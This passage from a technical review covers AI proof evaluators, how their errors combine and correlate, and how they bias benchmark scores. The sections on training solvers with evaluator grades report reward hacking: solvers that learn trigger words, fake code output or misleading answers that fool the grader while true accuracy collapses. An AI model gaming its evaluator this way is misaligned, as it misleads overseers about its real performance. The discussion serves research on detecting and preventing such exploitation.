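| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

The researchers conclude that most of the stronger models' apparent false rejections were based on real, critical errors. By their count, this was true of a narrow majority, 27 of 50, across the three stronger models, and of fewer than half for GPT-5. They were also judging objections from their own method. But if even some of these errors are real, other studies that use the same human grades, including the one by Naik and colleagues, have also underestimated how often evaluators are right to reject a proof. For the small Qwen model, 18 of 20 objections were unfounded, so most of its apparent false rejections really were false.

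The method also helped when a solver used the objections to revise its proofs. On the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points out of 42 without any checking. With twelve readings of each draft, it scored 17 and used about ten times as many tokens. With progressive checking, it scored 22 and used about eight times as many. Each score comes from a single final proof per problem, so luck could account for part of the difference. On one problem, the final proof scored 6 points without checking and 4 with either form of checking.

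### Weighting the evaluators

Majority and any-objection rules treat every evaluator alike, which wastes information when some are more accurate than others. For independent evaluators, the best rule extends the earlier odds calculation. Each acceptance multiplies the odds by that evaluator's T/F, and each rejection multiplies them by its (1 − T)/(1 − F).

At the rates Kong and colleagues measured on VerifierBench, an acceptance by GPT-5.5 multiplies the odds that a proof is correct by about 3. A rejection by Claude Opus 4.8, which rarely rejects anything correct, divides them by about 10. If GPT-5.5 accepts a proof and Claude rejects it, a simple vote would be a tie, but the odds should fall to a little under a third of their starting value.

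This calculation fails if the evaluators share errors. Two evaluators that always agree provide no more evidence than one, but multiplying their ratios counts that evidence twice. The weights therefore have to account for how often the evaluators make the same mistakes, as well as how accurate each one is.

Weaver, a 2025 method by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, learns weights for many weak evaluators and combines their outputs into one score. In Iyengar's comparison, this score worked well on MATH-500 and poorly on GPQA. On MATH-500, a majority vote on the same data gave no gain, while the weighted score gave a large one. The score uses reward models as well as yes-or-no verdicts, so the weighting may not account for all of the gain.

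### Arguing for each grade in turn

Running an evaluator 16 times mostly repeats its first impression. MABGrader, the procedure that Ospanov and colleagues tested on Trojan-Bench, makes the model consider alternatives. It works as follows:

1. For each grade from 0 to 7, the model writes a case for giving the proof that grade.
2. The same model, with different instructions, rates how fair each case is on a scale from 1 to 5, which the system converts to a score between 0 and 1.
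3. The system then decides which case to have rated again. It favours grades with high average ratings and grades with few ratings so far.
4. After 16 rounds of rating, it settles on the grade with the best support.

The third step uses a standard method for "multi-armed bandit" problems, named after a gambler who has to learn which of several slot machines pays best. At round t, the system picks the grade g with the highest value of

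average rating of g + c√(2 ln t / N_g)

where N_g is the number of ratings g has had. The second term is large for grades with few ratings, and the constant c, which the researchers set to 0.25, controls how much that matters.

The table compares MABGrader with a majority vote, which takes the most frequent of 16 grades. For the majority vote, it shows the kappa and bias under whichever of three sets of instructions gave the best kappa.

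| Model | Majority of 16: kappa | Majority of 16: bias | MABGrader: kappa | MABGrader: bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.66 | −0.71 | 0.66 | −0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | +1.33 | 0.63 | +0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41 | +1.89 | 0.57 | −0.98 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.28 | +2.15 | 0.35 | +0.20 |

MABGrader helped the three models that graded too generously but barely helped the fourth. This fits the idea that repeated grading cannot correct a bias that every run shares. Kimi's average bias almost disappeared, but its kappa stayed low because its grades for individual proofs were still far off. Ospanov and colleagues also had other models score the 16 gradings and kept the highest-scoring one, which gave a lower kappa than a majority vote in 13 of 16 comparisons.

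MABGrader relies on a reference solution and a marking scheme both to argue for each grade and to rate those arguments. Ospanov and colleagues therefore say that it can't grade without them, which rules it out for open problems. They suggest having the model first write an outline of the expected proof, but they have not tried this.

### Why evaluators make the same mistakes

Using evaluators from different companies makes their errors more independent, but less so than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one covering 349 models and the other 71. For each pair of models, they took the questions both had got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer.

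On the smaller leaderboard, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. On the larger one, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, against about 13% for random choice. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the two models.

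Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 7 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2 on the smaller. Sharing a base architecture added about 8 points on the larger leaderboard. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company, architecture and size. The strongest evaluators, which a user would most want on a panel, may therefore be the least independent.

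*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel and colleagues, reached a similar conclusion using a measure that adjusts for accuracy and accounts for the probability a model gives each option. According to Kim and colleagues' summary, more capable models made more similar mistakes, and evaluators favoured models similar to themselves.

Two models can agree on a wrong answer without sharing a blind spot that is special to language models. Some wrong options are tempting to anyone, and if the answer key is wrong, two models that are both right will appear to have made the same mistake. Multiple-choice answers are also weak evidence of whether two evaluators would miss the same gap in a proof. Iyengar's finding that a third of wrong MATH-500 answers were accepted by most of a panel is more direct evidence for mathematics.

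Correlations between models' errors can also exaggerate how much their blind spots overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Each error is the difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome is the same for all three models, so a surprising event pushes all their errors in the same direction, even if they share no blind spot. The suggested causes are still plausible: overlapping training text, similar methods of training on human feedback, and similar architectures.

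An evaluator may also prefer its own output, but this is hard to distinguish from the effect of shared mistakes. Kim and colleagues had the most accurate model from each company mark other models' answers by comparing them with its own. It accepted a wrong answer whenever it had made the same mistake, and some of these evaluators were especially lenient toward models from their own company. The evaluators saw only the chosen options, so these results did not require a preference for a familiar style.

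When an evaluator reads full solutions, style could also affect its judgment. Lu and colleagues found that models gained least from checking their own work, which either shared mistakes or style could explain. To find out which, researchers could have an evaluator judge the same flawed argument in its own wording and in another model's. If it accepted both versions equally often, the cause would be a shared mistake. Ospanov and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving Claude Opus 4.6 out of their tests, because it had written their synthetic flawed proofs.

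When a panel gives grades instead of verdicts, a standard formula shows how much correlation costs. Suppose n evaluators are equally accurate and each pair's errors have correlation ρ. Averaging their grades reduces random error as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent grades would. At a correlation of 0.5, eight evaluators are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no panel of any size is worth more than 2. Three evaluators with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 2.1, so they would beat the panel of eight at less than half the cost. Averaging does nothing about a bias that the whole panel shares, such as grading every weak proof two points too high.

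## Training solvers on an evaluator's grades

Developers can also train the solver by reinforcement learning, with the evaluator's grades as the reward. Unlike voting and larger panels, this changes the solver itself. It lets developers train on proofs as well as on problems with an answer key. But training also changes the solutions that the evaluator has to judge. If the evaluator wrongly accepts some rare kind of solution, training may lead the solver to produce it more often.

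### How a grade becomes a reward

Most of the experiments below use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant:

1. The solver writes a group of solutions to one problem, often between 4 and 16.
2. The evaluator grades them. With a yes-or-no grade, an accepted solution earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the solution's advantage.
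4. The program adjusts the solver to make solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If the evaluator accepts two of eight solutions, each accepted solution has an advantage of about +1.7 and each rejected one about −0.6. If it accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the solver learns nothing from that problem.

A correct solution earns a reward of 1 with probability T and a wrong one with probability F, so their average rewards are T and F. The gap between these averages is T − F, whatever the base rate. It is 1 for a perfect evaluator, 0 for one that accepts at random, and 0.7 for the evaluator in the earlier examples (T = 0.9, F = 0.2). The gap equals 2 × balanced accuracy − 1, so the 87.7% that Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged on olympiad proofs corresponds to a gap of about 0.75.

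Selection depends on the ratio of T to F, so the best evaluator for selection may be a poor one for training. An evaluator that accepts 10% of correct solutions and 1% of wrong ones has a ratio of 10, more than twice that of the evaluator with T = 0.9 and F = 0.2. But the gap between its T and F is only 0.09, because it gives most correct solutions the same reward as wrong ones.

### When random errors only slow training

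Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this gap implies for GRPO. In their simplest model, the base rate p on a given problem changes at a speed of

η × (T − F) / √(s(1 − s)) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the size of each training step and s = Tp + F(1 − p) is the share of solutions that the evaluator accepts. Only T − F can be negative, so its sign decides the direction. If T exceeds F, the solver improves until it is always right. If they are equal, it drifts, and if F is larger, it gets worse until it is always wrong.

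According to this model, the evaluator's errors affect how fast the solver learns but not where it ends up, as long as T exceeds F. At a base rate of 40%, the evaluator with a gap of 0.7 would improve the solver 69% as fast as a perfect evaluator would. At a base rate of zero, the solver doesn't improve, because there are no correct solutions to reward.

The slowdown can be much larger near the end of training. The solver's remaining error rate eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time, if the evaluator never rejects a correct solution, but only in proportion to 1/t if it sometimes does. Reducing the error rate to a hundredth of its current value would then take 100 times the training time so far, instead of 10 times. With a limited training budget, the slower improvement may look like a lower final accuracy.

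Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by randomly corrupting the rewards of a small Qwen model that was learning to write Python. Accuracy rose when T exceeded F and fell when F exceeded T. Accuracy also varied with the type of error. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of errors in training rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that with a gap of 0.3 between T and F, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances. It scored 20.8 with uncorrupted rewards.

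How the errors are distributed also matters, even when they are random. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short Python tasks and flipped some of the test results that determined its reward. The table shows the model's best scores with a flip probability of 10%.

| What the researchers flipped | Best score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 |
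| All results for a whole group of solutions | 0.891 |
| All results for one solution | 0.864 |
| Single test results | 0.854 |

All three kinds of flip shrink the average gap between good and bad programs by the same 20%. Flipping a whole group reverses what the solver learns from that problem, but the other 90% of groups outweigh the flipped ones. Flipping results separately can create a difference between equally good programs, which GRPO then treats as real. This probably explains the lower scores, although some settings had only two training runs.

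The solver tolerated a lot of error when whole groups had their grades flipped. With 20% of groups flipped, its average score late in training was within about 1 point of the uncorrupted run's, and with 30% it was 2 points lower. The score fell substantially at 40%, where the gap between the rates at which correct and incorrect answers are marked correct is still 0.2.

Some models tolerate wrong rewards less well than others. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers flipped the rewards for a share of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with 40% flipped, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with 30% flipped, even though T − F was 0.4, which in theory should only slow learning.

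Some solvers have also improved when T equalled F. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, nearly as much as the 29.1 points from correct rewards. Researchers still disagree about the cause. The model may have seen the test before, and random rewards may have drawn out answers it had memorized. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 54.6% of them, while Llama 3.1 8B could complete 3.8%. The gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, and Llama models improved little or got worse.

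Claims that solvers can learn from wrong answer keys have a similar weakness. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) found that training data others had described as 100% wrong contained correct answers. After they removed these, a solver trained on the wrong answers was 8–10% less accurate on mathematics benchmarks than one trained on correct answers.

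### Errors that the solver can learn to trigger

Rad and colleagues assume that the evaluator is equally likely to accept any wrong solution. Real evaluators accept some kinds of wrong solution far more often than others. In an invented example, a solver writes 100 solutions in two styles. The evaluator accepts every correct solution and anything that looks like computer code.

| Style | Solutions | Correct | Accepted | Average reward |
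|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step working | 95 | 57 | 57 | 0.60 |
| Code with made-up output | 5 | 0 | 5 | 1.00 |

T is 100%, and F is 5 out of 43, or about 12%, so the gap is a large 0.88. But code earns more reward on average than honest working, so training favours code. If the solver ends up writing only code, it earns full reward, gets every problem wrong, and F rises to 100%. The value of F measured before training therefore does not predict the outcome.

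Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, produced this kind of failure under controlled conditions. Their solvers learned to add and subtract decimals, and a program that knew the right answers gave the rewards. The researchers then planted errors in the program. Planted false acceptances had very different effects depending on what triggered them:

- When the program accepted any solution containing "Certainly", the solver learned to begin with that word and mostly kept its correct reasoning. Once it could earn full reward every time, it had no reason to improve. Gupta and Joshi put its final accuracy at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under a program without errors.
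- When the trigger was "python", the solver learned to write code-like text with invented results, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.
- When the program accepted answers close to the right one, nearly every wrong answer was passing by about step 50, and accuracy stopped rising.

A higher error rate did not always harm training more. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer could make the solver collapse, while accepting them on both sides only made it plateau, even though that rule accepts more wrong answers. Under the one-sided rule, the solver can presumably get more reward by shifting its answers away from the right one, toward the accepted side.

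False rejections did less harm because the solver could learn to avoid them. When the program rejected correct answers that used a common piece of formatting, the solver dropped the formatting and then improved almost as usual. When the program rejected correct answers in English, a solver switched to Chinese. An evaluator that rejects valid but unusual proofs might similarly push a solver towards conventional ones, and a very strict evaluator might teach it to write out every routine step.

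These results refute the claim that training works whenever T exceeds F. They rely on artificial, planted errors, but Gupta and Joshi cite experiments with real evaluators. Evaluators with an accuracy of 81% or less left a solver worse than it started, while those with 92% or more improved it. If the accuracy test contained equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, an accuracy of 81% means that T exceeded F by 0.62.

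Even if the solver doesn't exploit the evaluator, the gap between T and F can shrink as the solver improves, because a stronger solver's errors are harder to detect. Gupta and Joshi note that in Zhou and colleagues' study, one evaluator's F rose from 32% to 83% as the solvers got stronger. If its T had stayed at 90%, the gap would have fallen from 0.58 to 0.07.

### DeepSeekMath-V2

DeepSeekMath-V2, by Shao and colleagues, is the most fully described attempt to train a solver to write proofs using grades from an evaluator that has no reference solution. They improved the evaluator and the solver in turn, trying to keep the evaluator ahead of the solver.

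They began with 17,503 contest problems from the website Art of Problem Solving. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them several times, and experts scored a sample as 1, 0.5 or 0. If the expert's score is s and the evaluator's is s′, the evaluator's reward in the first stage was

1 − |s′ − s|

or zero if its report did not follow the required format. An evaluator that gave a hopeless proof 0.5 would earn 0.5, for example.

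This formula leaves out the list of errors, so Shao and colleagues added the meta-verifier described earlier, which they trained on experts' scores for the evaluator's reports. In the second stage, they multiplied the evaluator's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score with entirely invented criticism received no reward. They also trained the evaluator on the experts' scores, so the final model could rate reports as well as write them.

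The solver had to write a proof and an assessment of it in the evaluator's format, ending with a score. The evaluator's score for the proof made up 76% of the solver's reward. The other 24% came from multiplying the closeness of the two scores by the meta-verifier's rating of the solver's assessment. The table shows the total reward when that rating is perfect.

| Evaluator's score for the proof | Solver's score for its own proof | Reward |
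|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

When a proof fails, the solver earns more by admitting it than by claiming success, and still more by fixing the fault. But the formula rewards agreement with the evaluator, which is not always the same as honesty. If the evaluator misses a fatal error, a solver that points it out earns at most 0.76, while one that declares the proof perfect can earn 1.

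As the solver improved, it wrote flawed proofs that the evaluator often failed to catch in a single reading. These were useful for training the evaluator, but experts needed more and more time to label them. Shao and colleagues gradually automated the labelling:

1. The evaluator analyses each new proof several times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a fault, the model checks that analysis several times, and the analysis counts as valid if most of the checks confirm it.
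3. If enough valid analyses give the proof the lowest score it received, that score becomes the label.
4. If no analysis finds a fault that survives checking, the label is 1.
5. The system discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues say that the labels agreed well with experts' judgments but give no figure. The fourth step carries the most risk, because repeated readings by one model tend to miss the same faults. When every reading misses a fault, the label is 1, and the evaluator learns to accept that fault.

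The researchers used their own evaluator to grade the trained solver on 91 problems at the level of a Chinese high-school league. The solver scored higher than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every branch of mathematics tested. This is weak evidence because training had rewarded the solver for high grades from that same evaluator.

Expert grading of the contest results is much stronger evidence. For each contest problem, the final model wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 analyses. Experts graded the highest-scoring proof.

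| Contest | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The first two results were at gold-medal level, and the Putnam score of 118 out of 120 beat the best human score of 90. When the model did not fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real faults in its proof. Its proofs of the problems it fully solved passed all 64 analyses. At least on these 24 problems, exploiting the evaluator did not stop the solver from writing proofs that experts accepted.

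The contest results don't show how much of the success came from training on the evaluator's grades, because the search also used a lot of computation and Shao and colleagues did not run the same search with a solver trained another way.

### QED-Nano

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained QED-Nano, a solver with only 4 billion parameters, on about 5,000 olympiad-style problems. Their paper, *QED-Nano*, reports scores from before and after reinforcement learning, so it shows more clearly what the training adds.

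The evaluator, GPT-OSS-20B, graded each proof from 0 to 7. It followed a marking scheme that Gemini 3 Pro had written for the problem, using a method adapted from Ma and colleagues.

To choose an evaluator for training, Qu and colleagues subtracted each problem's average grade before comparing candidates. GRPO compares solutions to the same problem, so an evaluator that grades them all one point too high gives the same signal as an accurate one, as long as no grade reaches the top of the scale. After the subtraction, GPT-OSS-20B's grades differed from Gemini 3 Pro's by 1.19 points on average, and those of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B by 1.16. The researchers chose the smaller model because it was faster and cheaper. Giving it a reference solution slightly increased its error.

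Before reinforcement learning, the solver learned to imitate proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2. During reinforcement learning, it wrote 16 solutions per problem. Qu and colleagues left out problems that the original model never solved or solved at least 70% of the time, because the solver would have learned little from them.

The table shows results on two sets of proof problems, which Gemini 3 Pro graded, and on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad-level problems with known final answers.

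| Solver | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 4-billion-parameter model | 20.4% | 19.5% | 55.8% |
| After imitating proofs | 39.5% | 33.3% | 57.5% |
| After reinforcement learning | 40.0% | 44.9% | 67.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, the evaluator, as a solver | 38.3% | 38.4% | 61.5% |

Reinforcement learning added 11.6 points on ProofBench but almost nothing on IMO-ProofBench, where nearly all the improvement came from imitation. The 10-point gain on IMO-AnswerBench is the most convincing because those problems have answer keys. The solver had not trained on problems that ask only for an answer, so it had apparently learned more than how to earn high grades from the evaluator.

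QED-Nano also ended up a better solver than GPT-OSS-20B on all three sets, though only slightly on IMO-ProofBench. An evaluator can therefore help train a solver that surpasses it, at least when the evaluator has a marking scheme and the solver has first learned from a stronger model. When QED-Nano combined and rewrote many attempts, using about 22 times as many tokens, it reached 56.9% on IMO-ProofBench and 62.6% on ProofBench, close to DeepSeekMath-V2's scores.

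### Where reward and true accuracy parted

Other solvers have learned to exploit their evaluators. The clearest example in mathematics is in *From Accuracy to Robustness* by Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), a different group from the Huang and colleagues who tested the any-objection rule. The paper compares fixed rules with language models at deciding whether a solver's final answer matches a known one, which is a much easier task than judging proofs.

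They first tested the checkers on 8,000 existing solutions, using GPT-4o's verdicts as ground truth. Those verdicts agreed closely with human judgments on a sample of 1,000. When the rules graded one strong solver, over 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but they accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average and 78% on the hardest set. They rejected some correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as "180 minutes" for "3 hours". The share of correct answers they accepted also fell as the solvers got stronger.

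Language models recovered many of these answers. Huang and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to check answers that the rules had rejected. The training raised its precision on those answers from 68% to 73%, and its T from 49% to 62%. By these figures alone, the trained model should have been the better choice for training a solver.

It turned out to be worse. Huang and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 solver with each checker and averaged the solver's accuracy over six benchmarks at the best point of each run.

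| Source of the reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 41.0% |
| Rules only | 55.0% |
| Rules, then the untrained evaluator | 57.3% |
| Rules, then the trained evaluator | 55.6% |

At regular points in training, the researchers compared the solver's reward on 1,000 training problems with GPT-4o's verdicts on the same answers. With the trained evaluator, the two diverged after about 450 iterations. The reward surged, but the share of answers that GPT-4o judged correct later fell steeply, and training collapsed. The 55.6% in the table comes from the run's best point, so it does not reflect this collapse. When the rules or the untrained evaluator supplied the reward, it stayed close to GPT-4o's verdicts.

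Some evaluators accept empty or irrelevant outputs, and a solver can learn during training to produce them. The untrained evaluator also had such weaknesses. Huang and colleagues suspect that their solver was too weak to find them, so a stronger solver might have exploited both evaluators. Larger evaluators were generally harder to fool, but deliberately misleading outputs fooled a 72-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics 12.0% of the time on average, compared with 1.2% for a general model of the same size.

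Exploitation can also be harder to notice than a collapse, and could pass for real improvement. Gupta and Joshi describe a solver trained on the scores of an evaluator that grades single steps. When researchers rephrased the solver's outputs, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared, so much of the apparent progress was in wording.

None of this appeared in DeepSeekMath-V2's contest results or QED-Nano's benchmark scores, as far as their developers could tell. Both projects had protections that Huang and colleagues' trained evaluator lacked. Shao and colleagues kept retraining DeepSeekMath-V2's evaluator on the solver's newest proofs, and QED-Nano's evaluator had to justify its grade against a detailed marking scheme. No experiment has tested the effect of these differences separately, so they may not be the reason.

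### Remedies and their measured effects

Retraining the evaluator on outputs it wrongly accepted can remove a known weakness. In one set of experiments that Gupta and Joshi describe, this cut the average number of false acceptances per training run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that false acceptances had caused. But when the researchers searched for new weaknesses, they found outputs that the retrained evaluators still accepted 9% to 31% of the time. A solver that trains for long enough might produce them too.

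An evaluator that gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning may be harder to exploit. Huang and colleagues repeated their experiment with one. Throughout training, its reward stayed within 0.004 of the share of answers that GPT-4o judged correct, and accuracy didn't collapse. They suggest that written reasoning gives a solver more to manipulate. Direct verdicts may be less suitable for proofs, though, because evaluators generally judge proofs better when they reason first.

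Another approach is to sometimes replace the evaluator with ground truth. When planted errors had stopped Egashira and colleagues' solvers from improving, an error-free checker on every tenth step was enough for them to reach nearly full accuracy, though later. Preventing collapse required an error-free checker on every second step, and even then the solver kept producing the trigger. For proofs, the checker would have to be an expert or a formal proof, so using one on half of all training steps is rarely practical.

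A held-out evaluator judges the solver's work but never supplies its reward, so it can reveal exploitation but not prevent it. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o as a held-out evaluator, and QED-Nano used Gemini 3 Pro. Gupta and Joshi describe a solver trained on medical questions with a weak evaluator. As its reward rose during training, the share of newly credited points that a stronger panel judged wrong rose from 39% to 65%.

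A held-out evaluator can fail if it shares the training evaluator's blind spots. In another experiment in the survey, solvers trained with a reasoning evaluator learned to write outputs that also fooled a stronger held-out evaluator, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing test. Proofs leave less room for persuasive style than stories do, but agreement between two language models is weaker evidence than agreement with an expert.

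Expert audits avoid this problem, though they are usually small. An experienced member of Qu and colleagues' team read a sample of QED-Nano's proofs and found no clear sign that the solver was exploiting Gemini 3 Pro. The reader's grades agreed with Gemini's on most problems, though Gemini's were occasionally a little higher. The grades differed widely on one proof, a long calculation for a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which the reader rejected because it had an algebraic error and too many gaps. Other models had tried similar calculations, so Qu and colleagues do not think QED-Nano had learned this approach as a way to exploit the evaluator. A single reader checking a sample of proofs can rule out widespread exploitation but not an occasional weakness.

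Developers can also correct the rewards mathematically if they know T and F. Gupta and Joshi report that one such correction gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over uncorrected rules with real checkers. It did not help when the wrong answers in the key resembled the solver's own mistakes, even when the researchers supplied the true error rates. The correction treats errors as random, so it does not obviously protect against a solver that learns to exploit them.

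Formal proof can partly substitute for ground truth. A method called JURY-RL counts the solver's most common answer as correct only if a system can translate it into Lean and prove it there. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, solvers trained this way averaged 35.40 over nine benchmarks, almost the same as the 35.56 averaged by solvers trained with an answer key. The translation is still a weak point. The Lean check had a precision of 84.5%, so about one in six of the answers it accepted was wrong.

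## Estimating a model's accuracy from an evaluator's grades

A solver's score on a proof benchmark is often the share of its proofs that an evaluator accepts, or their average grade, so it depends on the evaluator as well as the solver. Anyone who knows the evaluator's error rates can convert the score into an estimate of true accuracy, but the estimate is less precise than the raw score. It can also be badly wrong if the evaluator is more lenient towards one solver than another.

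### Correcting the score

Let q be the pass rate, the share of a solver's solutions that the evaluator accepts. As before,

q = Tp + F(1 − p)

Solving for the solver's true accuracy gives

p = (q − F) / (T − F)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for imperfect medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model evaluators. In the earlier example with T = 0.9 and F = 0.2, the evaluator accepted 48 of 100 solutions, so the corrected estimate is (0.48 − 0.2)/(0.9 − 0.2) = 0.4, which matches the true accuracy of 40%.

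An uncorrected score is right only when false acceptances and false rejections are equal in number. For this evaluator, that happens at a true accuracy of 67%. The score is too high for solvers below that level and too low for those above it.

The rates Iyengar measured on MATH-500 (T = 0.931, F = 0.507) put the balance point at 88%. A solver that was always wrong would score 50.7%, and one that was always right would score 93.1%, so a one-point change in true accuracy moves the score by 0.42 points. The correction undoes this compression by dividing by 0.424, which also multiplies the sampling error by about 2.4.

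T and F are estimates too, usually from solutions that experts have graded. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance of the corrected accuracy that includes this uncertainty:

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)²F(1 − F)/m₀ + p²T(1 − T)/m₁] / (T − F)²

Here n is the number of solutions that only the evaluator graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and correct solutions that both the evaluator and experts graded.

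Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time and the MATH-500 evaluator grades 500 of its solutions. The expected score is 76.1%, with a standard error of 1.9 points. If T and F were known exactly, the corrected estimate would have a standard error of 4.5 points. If T and F are instead estimated from 200 expert-graded solutions, 120 correct and 80 wrong, the standard error rises to 7.7 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 75%.

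That interval is wide, but one around the raw score would be misleading. In simulations with T = 0.9 and F = 0.3, Lee and colleagues found that intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, while corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

If the 200 expert grades came from a random sample of the solver's solutions, they could also be used to estimate its accuracy directly. The standard error would be only 3.5 points, less than half that of the corrected score. Lee and colleagues show that, when the evaluator makes both kinds of error equally often, the correction does better than this direct estimate only if the evaluator is right more than about 85% of the time and the solver's accuracy is near the middle of the range. None of the seven evaluators they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, was good enough,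 but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

### When the ranking reverses

If T and F were the same for every solver, the more accurate solver would always have the higher expected score, and a user who only wanted a ranking would need no correction. If F differs, the ranking can reverse:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 60% | 55% |
| Correct solutions accepted (T) | 93% | 93% |
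| Wrong solutions accepted (F) | 30% | 50% |
| Score | 67.8% | 73.7% |
| Score corrected with the model's own T and F | 60% | 55% |
| Score corrected with model A's T and F | 60% | 69% |

Testing the models on more problems would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. Stronger solvers' errors tend to be harder to detect, so the grades probably exaggerate the stronger solver's lead more often than they reverse the ranking. A reversal like this one requires the weaker solver's wrong solutions to be more convincing than the stronger solver's. That could happen if the weaker solver belongs to the same model family as the evaluator or was trained on the evaluator's grades.

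In the last row, a developer measures T and F on one solver and reuses them for another, which requires less expert grading. The corrected gap is then the raw gap divided by T − F, so this correction can widen a false lead but never reverse it.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found both problems in real data. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Mistral Large then read their reasoning, with the final answer removed, and judged whether it led to the right answer.

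| | Mathematics: Gemma | Mathematics: Qwen | Biology: Gemma | Biology: Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 73.8% | 73.5% | 76.6% | 71.8% |
| Evaluator's score | 77.6% | 82.2% | 69.9% | 82.6% |
| Corrected with Qwen's T and F | 66.8% | 75.6% | 24.4% | 57.7% |
| Corrected with each model's own T and F | 72.0% | 75.6% | 57.5% | 57.7% |

In mathematics, the two models were practically tied, but the evaluator's grades put Qwen 4.6 points ahead. Correcting both scores with the evaluator's error rates on Qwen's answers nearly doubled that lead. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but the evaluator's grades put it almost 13 points lower. The distortion in both subjects came mainly from a difference in T between the two models. In biology, the evaluator accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's.

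T − F for Gemma in biology was only 0.09, so even the correction using Gemma's own rates was useless. It left a 95% interval of −64 to +53 points for the difference between the models.

Some of the judgments counted as errors may have been sound. The evaluator had to judge whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient, but Fiedler took the final answer as ground truth, so rejecting a right answer because of bad reasoning would have been counted as wrong.

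An evaluator that usually agrees with experts can still rank two solvers in the wrong order. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that an evaluator that grades about 90% of solutions correctly can still misstate a solver's accuracy by up to 10 points in either direction. It is therefore certain to rank two solvers correctly only if their true accuracies differ by more than 20 points.

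They also describe a case where the ranking is reversed. Suppose an evaluator answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and uses its own answers as the key. One solver gets all of those right plus another 5% of the set, and a second gets them right plus another 10%. Each extra right answer contradicts the key, so the first solver scores 95% and the second, more accurate solver scores 90%.

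### Adding a small expert-graded sample

Prediction-powered inference is a way of combining many evaluator grades with a few expert ones that doesn't require T and F:

1. The evaluator grades a large number of the solver's solutions.
2. Experts and the evaluator both grade a small random sample from the same solver.
3. The evaluator's average error in the sample is its pass rate there minus the experts' pass rate.
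4. Subtracting this error from the evaluator's pass rate on the large set gives the estimate.

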